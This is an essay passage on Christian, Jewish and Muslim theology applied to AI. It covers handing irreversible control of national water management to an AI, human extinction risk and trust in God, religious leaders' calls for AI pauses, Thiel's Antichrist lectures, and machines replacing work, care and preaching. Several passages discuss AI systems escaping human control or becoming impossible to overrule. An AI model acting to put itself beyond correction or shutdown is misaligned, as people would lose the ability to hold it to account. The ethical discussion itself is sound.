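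But a steward also has to answer to the owner, and Bauckham regards this responsibility to God as the main point of stewardship. A steward who permanently hands over control of an estate can no longer answer for what happens there. Leo XIV discusses delegated decisions and accountability in paragraphs 102 to 105 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. His later warning that people harmed by an AI with legal personhood would face "a faceless entity" also seems to apply. A farmer whose water the system had diverted could complain to his member of parliament, but she could do nothing about it.

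The creative vocation also gives reasons on both sides. The engineers have used their abilities well, and a country that refused to use the system at all would be burying its talent. Yet deciding whether a valley should become a reservoir or an orchard, or stay wild, is creative work too. If people accept the condition, the engineers' achievement will leave everyone after them with less to create. The International Theological Commission quotes Paul VI, who wrote that human beings are truly human only if they are "the architects of their own progress". A follower of Philip Hefner might be more willing to accept the condition, provided the resulting future was wholesome.

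People also disagree about what counts as "better." The system might produce more food by flooding a village, and skill at managing water cannot determine how much food a village is worth. Parliament could tell the system at the start how to weigh such things, but it would then be imposing its priorities on people not yet born, who could never change them.

### Whether a trustee may hand over the office

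Trustees often employ people who are more able than they are. English law lets them appoint an agent to manage investments, but requires them to keep the arrangement under review and to consider whether they need to step in. Similarly, in Exodus 18, Moses is wearing himself out judging disputes all day, so his father-in-law tells him to appoint other judges, but the hard cases still come to Moses.

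In the parable of the talents, the master tells the third servant that he should at least have left the money with the bankers, so that it would have come back with interest. A trustee may therefore use a more capable agent, and may even be at fault if she doesn't. But the master assumes that the bankers would have returned the money.

The Bible treats a permanent transfer differently. Because the land belonged to God, Israelites could not sell it permanently. They could only lease it until the next jubilee, which came every fifty years, at a price that depended on how many harvests remained (Leviticus 25:15–16). By analogy, the country could let an AI system manage its water for thirty years and then decide whether to renew the arrangement. The law was for ancient Israel and was meant to keep families from losing their farms for ever, so it does not directly forbid anything a modern parliament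 might do. However, God's reason for it, that the people are only tenants, applies to every country if theists are right about creation.

In the parable of the talents, the master takes a talent from one servant and gives it to another, so a theist can't rule out that the office of steward could pass to someone else. But the master makes that decision, and the servants do not choose their own replacements. Muslim jurists came to a similar conclusion about people who hold deposits.

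The story of Joseph shows what can go wrong even when the manager is excellent. Pharaoh puts Joseph in charge of Egypt because nobody else is as wise, but keeps the throne (Genesis 41:39–40). Joseph stores grain in the good years and saves the country from famine. In exchange for food, the Egyptians give him their money, animals, land and freedom, and they thank him for saving their lives (Genesis 47:13–25). Pharaoh could take back the task he had delegated, whereas his subjects had given up their independence. A later king who "did not know Joseph" then enslaves Joseph's own people (Exodus 1:8–14). Genesis does not condemn Joseph, and the Egyptians might have starved without him. Still, the powers that people give to a good manager can outlast the manager. An AI system could also change if the company updated it, sold it or failed to protect it from hackers.

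### Testing the offer

Theologians who worry about such a transfer tend to ask whether anyone could still answer for the decisions, whether people could reverse the transfer, and whether it would serve the vulnerable. The offer does badly on the first question. Members of parliament could answer for their vote, but not for something the system did forty years later that they had neither foreseen nor been able to stop. The International Theological Commission considers human intelligence irreplaceable, especially in matters of moral responsibility, so it would not accept the machine as a substitute. Even if the machine were a moral agent that could answer to God, citizens could not hold it to account. They can vote out the ministers now in office, although, as the company might point out, they can do little about the ones who drained the wells, most of whom have retired.

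A rule against doing anything irreversible would be useless. Many good decisions are permanent, such as eradicating smallpox, and delay can be irreversible too, if a species dies out or an underground reservoir collapses while parliament is debating. The company's condition is worse than most permanent decisions because it would take away the means of correcting later mistakes, and the evidence that there will be no such mistakes comes from ten years in one province.

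A legal right to overrule the system would not be enough either. If the country no longer had engineers who could run its power grid, parliament could vote to switch the system off but would not dare to. This may be an example of the commission's vicious circle. The country would have to keep training engineers, and perhaps let them run one region themselves, and so give up some of the efficiency it was hoping for.

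The company is right that ministers interfere for bad reasons. Parliament could deal with this by requiring a two-thirds majority and a year's delay to overrule the system. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, but they untied him once the ship was past.

The offer looks best when one considers the vulnerable. If the system would really save poor people from thirst, they would suffer from a refusal, and citizens with plenty of water should be slow to refuse on their behalf in the name of human dignity. But poor people would also lose something if nobody could overrule the system. Francis quotes the bishops of Paraguay, who say that every *campesino*, or small farmer, has a natural right to "a reasonable allotment of land" where he can make a home and support his family. To raise yields, the system might merge the small farms and feed their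 former owners better than before. The farmers would still have lost the land that the bishops say is theirs by right, and no court or election could return it.

A believer who cares about both stewardship and creativity should therefore want the country to use the system but reject the condition. If the company won't drop the condition, the answer depends on what would happen without the system. People can put up with a good deal of waste to govern themselves. If they were facing famine, they could reasonably accept the condition, as the Egyptians did, because stewardship includes keeping people alive. But if the company would let people starve rather than let them overrule its machine, they would have strong reason not to trust it with their water.

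## Whether trust in God makes caution unnecessary

Some believers reason that God made human beings on purpose, so he won't let machines replace them, whatever engineers do. If they are right, nobody needs to slow down AI development to save humanity, though there might be other reasons to do so.

### What God has promised

After the flood, God resolves never again to destroy every living creature (Genesis 8:21). He then makes a covenant, or binding promise, with Noah, Noah's descendants and all the animals (9:8–17). The promise doesn't depend on good behaviour, so human wickedness can't cancel it. Christians can add Jesus's promise that the gates of Hades will not prevail against his church (Matthew 16:18), since a church needs members. Paul also expects some people to be alive when Christ returns (1 Thessalonians 4:17), which would be impossible if humanity had already died out.

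In the covenant with Noah, God promises that no flood will destroy the earth again (Genesis 9:11). This is a promise about his own actions, and he doesn't promise to stop people from destroying themselves. 2 Peter treats the flood as a warning, since God destroyed the old world with water and is keeping the present one for fire (3:6–7).

The promise to the church doesn't protect any particular group of Christians. Augustine's North Africa was full of churches, and they dwindled away over the centuries after his death. God could keep the promise by preserving a few thousand believers on an island. Paul's words are better evidence, and someone who takes them literally has a real reason to think that a few humans will be alive at the end. But most of humanity could die first, and the survivors might live under machines, just as the Israelites were slaves in Egypt for generations while God's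 promise to Abraham still stood. At most, these promises rule out complete extinction, so humans could still be replaced in other ways.

Even a reliable promise of God's protection may not justify taking risks. In Matthew 4:5–7, the devil takes Jesus to the top of the temple and tells him to jump, quoting a psalm in which God sends angels to catch the faithful. Jesus doesn't dispute the psalm, but he refuses, saying that people must not put God to the test. A Christian who urged AI companies to hurry because God would protect us would be making the same argument as the devil.

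In Acts 27, Paul is on a ship in a storm when an angel tells him that everyone aboard will survive. When the sailors try to slip away in the lifeboat, Paul warns the soldiers that they can't be saved unless the sailors stay. He believes the angel but still thinks the ship needs its crew. In a Muslim tradition that makes the same point, a man asks Muhammad whether to tie up his camel or leave it loose and trust in God, and Muhammad tells him to tie it and trust in God.

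God has also let terrible things happen before. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people or more, including monks and nuns who nursed the sick. A believer can reply that every past disaster left survivors, whereas extinction would end the story God is telling. This is a fair point, but the plague still shows how badly people can misjudge what God will permit, though it doesn't show that God would permit extinction. If people were wrong about extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

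### Riedener's argument from Aquinas

In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, the philosopher Stefan Riedener (2021) argues that Christians should work hard to prevent human extinction. He begins with the better-known utilitarian case, in which total welfare is what matters. If humanity lasted another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time, each living for 100 years, there would be 100 million billion future lives. Raising the chance of this future by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then be worth as much as saving a billion lives.

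Riedener thinks Christians can reach a similar conclusion without the sum. He considers only cases where people cause their own extinction and no other intelligence takes over. He draws three arguments from Thomas Aquinas.

Aquinas thought that God's plan for us shows in our natural inclinations, which include having and raising children. He placed this duty on "the multitude" rather than on each person, so some people may stay celibate as long as enough others have children. The International Theological Commission's account of life as a gift lacked this collective duty. Riedener writes that if humanity caused its own extinction, it would fail collectively, permanently, and in every part of its purpose. This argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that natural inclinations reveal duties. Riedener also admits in a footnote that Paul seems to have wished everyone were celibate.

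His next argument is about pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin because a proud person aims above the place God gave him. On this view, decisions about life and death belong to God. If people built something they couldn't control and it killed them, they would have overrated their mastery and, in effect, made a decision about life and death on an enormous scale. Riedener counts preventing people from coming into existence as such a decision, though he says Christians can read the idea less strictly than Aquinas did. The argument is more convincing about the people such a machine would kill than about those who would never be born.

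He also argues from the value of human beings. Aquinas thought that humans are the only physical creatures that bear God's image, so in his view the physical world would lose that image without them. A utilitarian would see only a difference of degree between a planet of flourishing people and a planet with one contented lizard, but Aquinas would see a difference in kind.

Riedener leaves open what to say if humanity turned into an artificial intelligence and left mankind behind. His argument from the duty to continue the species would still apply, and so would his charge of pride if the successors took over by accident. But if the successors could know and love God, the universe would still contain what Aquinas valued most in it, and perhaps more of it. A Thomist who opposes succession therefore has to rely on the first two arguments or deny that a machine could have a mind.

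Riedener compares extinction with road accidents. A Christian may believe that nothing happens on the roads outside God's will, and may find comfort in that, but she should still stop at red lights and check her brakes. The philosopher Dominic Roser has suggested that Christianity allows people to give up some control. Riedener asks whether Christians may therefore check their brakes half as often as atheists. Roser could probably reply that faith should affect how much people worry but not how often they check their brakes.

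Aquinas allowed people to cause harm that they foresee but don't intend, provided that the good they seek is proportionate to the harm and they need to take the risk. Someone might also defend current technology on these grounds, since nobody intends to wipe out humanity. Riedener thinks it doesn't meet these conditions, because safety research and international agreements would reduce the danger without losing much of the benefit. He concludes that not causing extinction is a strict duty, like the duty not to kill, and that nobody can make up for breaking it by giving generously to the poor.

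This is reasonable to say to a company building a dangerous system, but it is less clear what it implies for a parishioner who has nothing to do with AI and could give £100 to either safety research or a food bank. We have a strict duty not to kill people, but we usually have no strict duty to stop others from killing. Riedener avoids this problem by treating humanity as a single agent that causes its own extinction. Hauskeller's warning applies here too, because in practice a few people would be making the choice for everyone else.

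An appeal to love for future people might be more persuasive to the parishioner. But Riedener suspects that Christian love is more about making existing people happy than about bringing more happy people into existence. *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, an essay for a Catholic publication, is more hopeful and suggests that a Christian imagination could help people feel connected to their descendants and willing to make sacrifices for them.

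### Beliefs about the end of the world

Christians disagree about the thousand-year reign of Christ in Revelation 20. Premillennialists think Christ will return before it begins, and they usually expect the world to become much worse first. Postmillennialists expect him to return after a long age in which Christianity has transformed the world. Amillennialists, including most Catholics, take the thousand years as a symbol of the present age and have no timetable.

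Neither premillennialism nor postmillennialism requires anyone to be careless, though either can encourage it. A premillennialist may see little point in repairing a world he believes is bound to get worse, and a postmillennialist may be complacent because she expects things to turn out well. Dwight Moody, a premillennialist and nineteenth-century American evangelist, compared the world to a wrecked ship and said that God had given him a lifeboat and told him to save as many people as he could, but he also founded schools. And a premillennialist who expects God to judge him soon has good reason not to help build something that might kill his neighbours.

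Jewish and Muslim traditions contain similar advice on this. Yohanan ben Zakkai, a first-century rabbi, reportedly said that if you are holding a sapling when people tell you the Messiah has come, you should plant it before going out to greet him. According to a saying attributed to Muhammad, a person holding a sapling when the last hour arrives should plant it if he can.

About four in ten American adults told the Pew Research Center (2022) that humanity is living in the end times. The psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada about when the world will end, what will cause it, whether they can influence it and whether the end will be good or bad. Nearly a third of the 1,409 people in the American sample thought the world would end in their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*.

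Survey participants who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action against them. Those who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention. Billet told DW that people who expect to play a part in the apocalypse, and a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others. So trust in God seems to go with less caution in practice, even if theologians say it shouldn't. The survey can't show that the belief causes the attitude, since people who expect God to end the world may also distrust governments for other reasons. Religious participants also agreed as much as non-religious ones that humans play an important role in the fate of the species.

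### What religious leaders ask for

In paragraphs 106, 107 and 110 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV calls for slower AI development and for "disarming" AI. Disarming someone takes away his weapons but leaves him alive, so the word fits limits on what AI may do better than it fits a ban. Leo was talking about a pause long before September 2026, when Anthropic and other AI companies called for a slowdown themselves (Wysocki, 2026, *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*). Two Catholic experts on AI said the companies' calls were worth heeding (Christian, 2026, *Experts*).

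On 28 September, reporters on the papal plane asked Leo what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks from AI. Donald Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a hoax. Leo replied that the experts' concerns were not "fake news", according to AP's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*. He said people can't "just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen", but also that he was not in panic mode and slept at night. This is close to Riedener's view of road safety. The pope's faith may help him sleep, but he doesn't offer it as a reason to do nothing.

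The Vatican's chief diplomat, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, sounded more alarmed that month. He said that humanity's future really is at risk and that no country can cope without common international rules, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, citing Reuters.

Earlier, in May 2025, the American evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that they supported AI tools that cure diseases but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

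On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do so safely and controllably (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Moore signed it, as did Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI. Kim warned against rushing to build "machines and mechanisms we cannot control". The statement soon had almost 65,000 signatures, according to the institute's newsletter (Future of Life Institute).

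A day after the release, Kim and Moore joined other Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome in a statement that AI must remain under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. In a passage that EPPC (2025) quotes, the signatories said that religious people share the duty to protect human dignity with companies and governments.

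Believers who sign such statements act as though the outcome depends on what people do. But the superintelligence statement falls short of what some of them believe. Its prohibition would end if scientists agreed that the technology was safe and the public wanted it, even if the public wanted machines to replace humanity. Someone who agrees with Leo that humanity must never be replaced would have to ask for another condition.

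Surveys suggest that many churchgoers are uneasy too, though mostly about other things. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September 2025 online survey of 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least once a month, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Of these, 61 per cent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, including 67 per cent of those with evangelical beliefs and 55 per cent of those without, according to Christianity Daily. In a separate survey of 1,039 evangelicals, about seven in ten said AI made them concerned about the future, and about as many called it dangerous (Outreach Magazine's *Evangelicals View AI with Cautious Optimism, New Study Reveals*).

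It is hard to say whether trust in God has much effect on how cautious people are about AI. In February 2026, 63 per cent of all American adults thought that AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), but this figure does not show whether trust in God affected their answers. A more useful survey would ask believers whether God would prevent human extinction, and then whether they wanted AI to slow down.

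### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who had hesitated over whether humanity should endure, thinks Christians should be more afraid of the people who promise to save them, and doesn't tell them to relax and trust God. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in much Christian tradition will rule the world before Christ returns. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found them "surprisingly libertarian", with their warnings about government overreach and a one-world state. Thiel repeated the series near the Vatican in March 2026, and has written two essays on the subject with Sam Wolfe in the magazine *First Things*.

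Thiel's argument begins with fear of a catastrophe from AI, nuclear weapons or the climate. No country can prevent it alone, so frightened people ask for a global authority. An authority that could stop dangerous research everywhere would have power over everyone, and nobody could escape it by moving abroad. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes Thiel as saying that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking about Armageddon "nonstop".

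Thiel and Wolfe cite Paul's warning about people who promise "peace and safety" (1 Thessalonians 5:3) and a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov in which the Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that Thiel calls climate activists and AI safety researchers the Antichrist's "legionnaires". Thiel thinks they mean no harm but are building institutions that a tyrant could use.

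People who want international rules on AI should take this seriously. A body strong enough to enforce a pause could abuse its power, and a frightened public might not look closely at what it was agreeing to. But countries have controlled dangerous things together without a world government. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can visit factories in almost every country without governing any of them. AI may be harder to police. 24 Kanal reports that Vatican officials compare it to nuclear arms but note that algorithms are invisible, while governments can count and guard warheads. An AI treaty might therefore need more intrusive inspections, and it would have to limit what the inspectors could do.

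Thiel's fear also counts against the race he wants to win. A company or country that built the first superintelligence might be able to overrule everyone else, and people could not move out of its reach.

Theologians have mostly attacked Thiel's use of the Bible. Thiel and Wolfe present a choice between "Antichrist or Armageddon", then say that Christians should refuse both and pray for new technologies. They borrow the idea of the *katechon*, a mysterious restrainer who holds back lawlessness in 2 Thessalonians 2, and assign part of that role to entrepreneurs. Douglas Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, answers that the dilemma isn't biblical, because the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and meets his end there. Farrow argues that technology can neither summon nor restrain the Antichrist unless Christ and Antichrist are themselves products of technology. He thinks that the lust for power,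 including that of technology companies, is what needs restraining, and he asks why the essays show so little interest in Jesus.

Thiel often cites the French thinker René Girard, his mentor at Stanford. According to Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, Girard used the Bible to expose violence, so his work can't support a restrainer who keeps order by force. Lichtenberg adds that Solovyov's Antichrist falls from favour when he can't answer an old monk who asks what he believes about Christ. Christians can use the story to test a ruler's faith, but not to decide whether to sign a treaty. Benanti called Thiel's plan for the Rome lectures "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026).

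Some critics point out that the theory is convenient for an investor in lightly regulated technology. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but he could profit from it and still be right. Lichtenberg's other, more serious complaint is that if people who want to regulate AI are working for the Antichrist without knowing it, nobody can discuss with them whether a particular regulation is any good.

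According to the National Catholic Reporter, Thiel told an audience in Aspen in June 2026 that Pope Leo was inadvertently working for the Chinese communists. He argued that the encyclical might influence American policymakers but that China's leaders would ignore it. The church historian Massimo Faggioli thought this showed the mentality of someone at war, for whom "whoever is not working with us is working for the enemy".

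Leo has asked for international institutions, and for political leaders and AI companies to come together. Thiel would have a point if Leo wanted only the West to slow down. China's leaders don't seem wholly indifferent either. AP reports that Xi Jinping told Trump in September that AI should always be under human control, and that the two agreed to explore a way of notifying each other about AI incidents that affect national security. Such an arrangement would be much less than the slowdown Leo wants, but it wouldn't put any authority above either government.

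## Machines in place of people in work, care and worship

Even if governments agreed never to build a superintelligence, companies could still use existing AI to replace clerks, carers and perhaps preachers. Humanity would survive this, so the arguments about extinction don't apply. Believers who object have to explain what people lose when a machine does their jobs, keeps their parents company or leads their worship.

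### The worker and the product

Catholics usually approach the question of jobs through John Paul II's encyclical on work, *Laborem Exercens* (1981). He distinguishes work in the objective sense, meaning what people produce and the tools they use, from work in the subjective sense, meaning the person who does it. A baker produces bread, but by baking she becomes skilled and reliable, supports her family and earns the trust of the people who eat her bread. John Paul thought work gets its dignity mainly from the person who works. In an excerpt published as *Neither Cog, Nor Instrument*, he concludes that work is "for man" and not man "for work".

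Suppose an insurer replaces a claims clerk with software, still pays its customers' claims, and pays her full salary for life. On John Paul's account, she has still lost something, because the job helped her grow as a person and a salary alone doesn't. He wrote that machines are normally the worker's ally but can become an enemy if they supplant him and take away his satisfaction and responsibility.

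This argument doesn't show that the clerk needs that job, or any job. John Paul counts almost any human activity as work, paid or not. She could use her salary to run a food bank or look after her grandchildren, and might grow more that way than she did at the insurer.

It is also hard to separate the value of work to the worker from the value of what it produces. Digging holes and filling them in would exercise someone's patience, but hardly anyone would find it fulfilling, because nobody needs the holes. If a machine gave everyone better bread for free, the baker could still bake, but her neighbours would no longer depend on her. John Paul's argument is strongest if the good of work includes being needed, which a hobby may not replace.

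### Leo XIV on unemployment

In chapter four of the Vatican letter *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo says that people who work continue God's own work in some way and learn to build together what none of them could build alone. He therefore thinks financial help for the poor may be necessary in an emergency but "cannot become the sole response". If only a small fraction of people had jobs, he writes, many others would face "forced inactivity", with no responsibilities or daily tasks, however advanced their society was.

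He wants technology to relieve people of arduous, repetitive or dangerous tasks, but he says that protecting employment must remain the general rule and that higher profits can't justify systematically sacrificing jobs. He also worries about people who keep their jobs but have to match the speed of a machine that monitors them. He points out that AI depends on millions of poorly paid workers who label data and screen disturbing material.

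Leo makes three main proposals. Whenever companies introduce automation, they should take verifiable steps to protect jobs, retrain workers and give them a say. Public policy should make continuous training available to everyone, so that workers don't bear the whole burden of adapting. Companies should also judge their success partly by the quality and dignity of work. Elsewhere in the chapter he asks for taxes and social protection that correct the concentration of wealth, and for measures of development that go beyond gross domestic product.

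These proposals would help a bookkeeper whose firm buys new software, if there is another job she could train for. They would help much less if machines could do every job better than people. A critic on the Catholic website Catholic Stand complains that the chapter retreats into "the categories of 1891 and 1981", the years of *Rerum Novarum* and *Laborem Exercens*. The complaint is mostly fair, since retraining assumes that employers still need people. Leo does say that where work is disappearing, societies must rethink how work is connected to citizenship, so that people without jobs can still take part. But he says little about what those people would do all day, which in his own view matters as much as their income.

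### Whether release from work would be good

A believer could also welcome the end of work. In Genesis 3:17–19, after Adam disobeys, God curses the ground so that it grows thorns and tells Adam he will eat bread by the sweat of his face. If toil is a punishment, there seems to be little reason to seek more of it.

The curse in Genesis 3 does not oblige anyone to put up with toil. James Young Simpson, the Edinburgh doctor who introduced chloroform in childbirth, made this point in 1847 in reply to people who cited the same chapter as evidence that God wanted women to suffer in labour. He argued that, on their reading, farmers should not pull up thistles and nobody should use an ox or a steam engine to avoid sweating.

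In Genesis, God gives Adam the garden to till before the Fall. Most Christians conclude that sin made work painful but that work itself is good. Isaiah hopes for a new creation in which people still work, but without futility or exploitation. They live in the houses they build and eat the fruit of the vineyards they plant (65:21–22).

The sabbath is a better reason to think that people could live well without jobs. God rests on the seventh day and commands the Israelites to rest too, along with their slaves, their animals and the foreigners living among them (Exodus 20:8–11). The Jewish theologian Abraham Joshua Heschel argued in *The Sabbath* (1951) that the weekdays exist for the sake of the sabbath, rather than the sabbath being a way to get more work out of people during the week. If he was right, a society whose machines did most of the work might have more of the rest that people had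 been working for.

But unemployment often feels nothing like a sabbath. When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that the villagers borrowed fewer library books than before, although they had far more time to read. They were also very poor, so the study can't show what would have happened if they had kept their wages. But their free time also differed from a sabbath, when everyone rests together, nobody is ashamed of resting, and meals and prayers fill the day. The sabbath commandment also tells people to work for the other six days.

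Leo could accept most of this, since he asks for a proper balance between work, leisure and rest. He objects to inactivity that people haven't chosen. Release from labour could be good for the insurance clerk if she had other people who needed her and if her neighbours were free too, but money alone would not give her either of these.

### A lonely man and his chatbot

*Antiqua et Nova* says that AI cannot currently establish "authentic relationships". It argues that people are made to know one another and to give themselves in love, which a chatbot cannot do because it has no self to give. In paragraph 100 of his encyclical, Leo grants that a machine's imitation of empathy, friendship or even love can be "genuinely helpful", but he says that simulated words build only the appearance of a relationship. He worries less that people will mistake the machine for a person than that they will gradually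 stop wanting human company.

An 84-year-old widower might talk to a chatbot every evening about football and his late wife, knowing that it is a program. He can no longer manage the stairs of his building, his friends are dead, and his daughter calls once a month from abroad.

Chris Olah's findings leave open whether anyone is there inside the machine. If nobody is, Leo is right that the widower doesn't have a relationship with it, but it doesn't follow that he should stop talking to it. Novels and the radio keep people company too, and nobody tells a lonely man to switch off the radio because the presenter doesn't know him. Leo's fear that the widower will lose his desire for human company is more serious. It would be justified if the widower stopped answering his daughter's calls or turned down a lunch club that offered to fetch him. If the chatbot encouraged him to ring her more often,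 it would have the opposite effect.

The dicasteries quote Jesus's command to "love one another", but the widower can't do anything for the chatbot, so something is missing even if he goes on wanting company. Perhaps he used to mend his neighbours' bicycles and misses being useful more than being listened to. A chatbot could ask him how to fix a puncture, but it has no bicycle, while a teenager from the next floor might need to know.

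The objection applies most strongly to the people around him. Jesus tells his followers that when they visited the sick they were visiting him (Matthew 25:36–40). A parish that bought the widower a chatbot subscription and stopped visiting him would have failed in its duty, even if he was content. Leo adds that people learn to care by doing it, for example by reading to a child or sitting with someone old. So his neighbours have good reason to visit, but nobody should take the chatbot away before they come.

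Carers do much besides keeping people company. Leo approves of technology that helps people to plan and organise care, and a believer could also accept machines that provide some of it. A disabled woman might prefer being washed by a machine to being washed by a rota of strangers, and she might enjoy her sister's visits more if her sister no longer had to lift her. The argument about relationships gives no reason to refuse her the machine, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for the visits.

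### Why a machine cannot give the sacraments

Machines have long done chores in places of worship. *A blessing or a burden?* (2025), a study of how church workers regard a social robot, mentions a coin-operated holy water dispenser that a temple installed in 215 BC to save its priests trouble. Letting a machine do what only a priest may do is a much bigger step.

The sacraments are rites, such as baptism and communion, through which many Christians believe God gives grace. In Catholic teaching, a valid sacrament needs the right materials, the right words and a minister who intends to do what the Church does. Most sacraments also need an ordained minister, and the Catholic Church ordains only baptised men.

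In Catholic teaching, the minister of a baptism doesn't have to be good, or even to believe. In an emergency anyone may baptise, including an atheist, by pouring water, saying the words and intending what the Church intends. So a machine's lack of faith doesn't disqualify it. A robot could pour the water and play a recording of the words, but if it is only a tool it can't intend anything, so the baptism would be invalid.

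Even if a machine had a will, Catholics would still have a reason to refuse to let it administer sacraments. Thomas Aquinas considered whether angels could do so and answered that the sacraments get their power from what Christ suffered as a human being, so their ministers should be human too, although God could make an exception. By the same reasoning, being better than priests at everything would not qualify a machine.

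Protestants generally reach the same conclusion from the idea of a calling. The Lutheran Augsburg Confession of 1530 says that nobody should preach publicly or administer the sacraments without a regular call, and a church calls its ministers from among its members.

Believers have objected when machines came close to the priest's role. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI "priest" on the website Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of its launch, after a public backlash. In 2024 a church in Lucerne put an AI avatar of Jesus in a confessional booth for two months to answer visitors' questions. The University of Groningen's *Is AI a Religion?* reports that reviews were mixed and that some visitors thought the avatar offered little more than religious clichés.

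### Experiments with robot preachers

A sermon isn't a sacrament, so church rules leave more room for machines to preach. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), the psychologists Jackson, Yam and colleagues tested how people respond to such preaching. They expected listeners to care whether a preacher had made sacrifices for the faith, because people learn from those who back up their words with actions that involve risk or sacrifice. Someone who says a strange mushroom is safe, for example, is more convincing if he eats it. A celibate monk has given something up for what he teaches, which a robot can't do.

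Their first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar gives a 25-minute sermon. The researchers surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher, gave each of them 1,000 yen (about $8), and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Sixty-eight per cent of those who had heard Mindar donated, compared with 80 per cent of those who had heard a human. But the researchers had not assigned visitors to a preacher at random, and the two sermons were different. Only 39 per cent of Mindar's listeners believed in God, compared with 62 per cent of the others. The gap in donations remained when the researchers allowed for this difference.

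In the second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, Jackson and colleagues used the same sermon throughout and chose at random which days the robot would preach. They gave each of the 239 visitors five Singapore dollars. Visitors who heard the robot gave roughly a quarter less to the temple, were less willing to hand out its flyers, and rated the preacher and the temple as less credible. This is better evidence, but the researchers randomised days rather than people and ran the study for only two weeks. If a few of the robot's days happened to attract less generous visitors, the result could look more certain than it is.

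In the third study, 274 people, recruited online as Christians, read the same sermon. Some believed a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had. They rated how committed they would feel if they heard it at their own church, averaging 6.41 out of 10 for the preacher and 5.41 for the program. The difference in credibility was larger, at 7.55 against 4.40. Statistically, readers found the program less credible because they thought it had less of a mind. However, they were only imagining their reactions, and the study predates the release of ChatGPT.

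Newer studies suggest that believers are willing to take advice from machines. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in March and September 2025 and found that more religious people asked chatbots for moral advice more often. This seems to be mainly because they seek moral advice more often from all kinds of sources. In a Barna poll of 1,514 American adults in November 2025, 34 per cent of practising Christians agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, according to Christianity Daily's *American Christians Say AI Spiritual Advice Is as Trustworthy*. Duke's Fuqua School of Business reports in *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* that, in experiments, prompting people to think about God made them more willing to follow AI recommendations, including those about dental treatments and financial products.

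These results are compatible with the temple experiments, because people can consult a chatbot as they would a book and still not want one to preach. Churchgoers are almost evenly divided about pastors using AI to help prepare sermons, which falls between the two. In the Lifeway survey of American Protestants, 44 per cent approved and 43 per cent disapproved, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI's Impact on Christianity*.

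In interviews, two believers feared that a machine would take the place of God rather than of a priest. One, a participant in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), worried that arguing with an AI could put it "between the user and God". The other, a Hindu man interviewed for *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026), objected to videos in which Krishna says things that are not in the *Bhagavad Gita*, and thought it wrong for an app to claim that Krishna would answer his questions.

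### Which tasks each argument keeps for people

A Catholic hospital would have to apply all these arguments at once. None of them reserves reading scans, lifting patients or washing sheets for people, and Genesis 3 gives a reason to welcome machines taking over the hardest of these jobs. But John Paul's argument requires the hospital to care what happens to the radiologist and the laundry worker. If it can't find them other work worth doing, it has harmed them, even if it gives them a generous pension.

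The argument about relationships implies that someone should sit with a dying patient who wants company, and that a doctor rather than a screen should tell her she is dying. A chatbot could still keep her company at night if nobody else was free, but the hospital would be misusing the chatbot if it employed fewer night nurses as a result.

A machine could draft the chapel's Sunday sermon without breaking any rule about sacraments. The temple experiments suggest that patients might take the sermon less seriously if they knew a machine had drafted it, but that could change as people get used to AI. Only a priest can anoint the sick, though, and neither better machines nor a shift in opinion would change that. This argument is the firmest, but it covers very few tasks and has no force for a patient who doesn't believe in sacraments. John Paul's argument applies to almost every job in the building,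 but it doesn't establish that any particular job must be done by a human. The case for human company at the bedside should appeal to patients of any religion or none.

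## What scripture can and cannot settle

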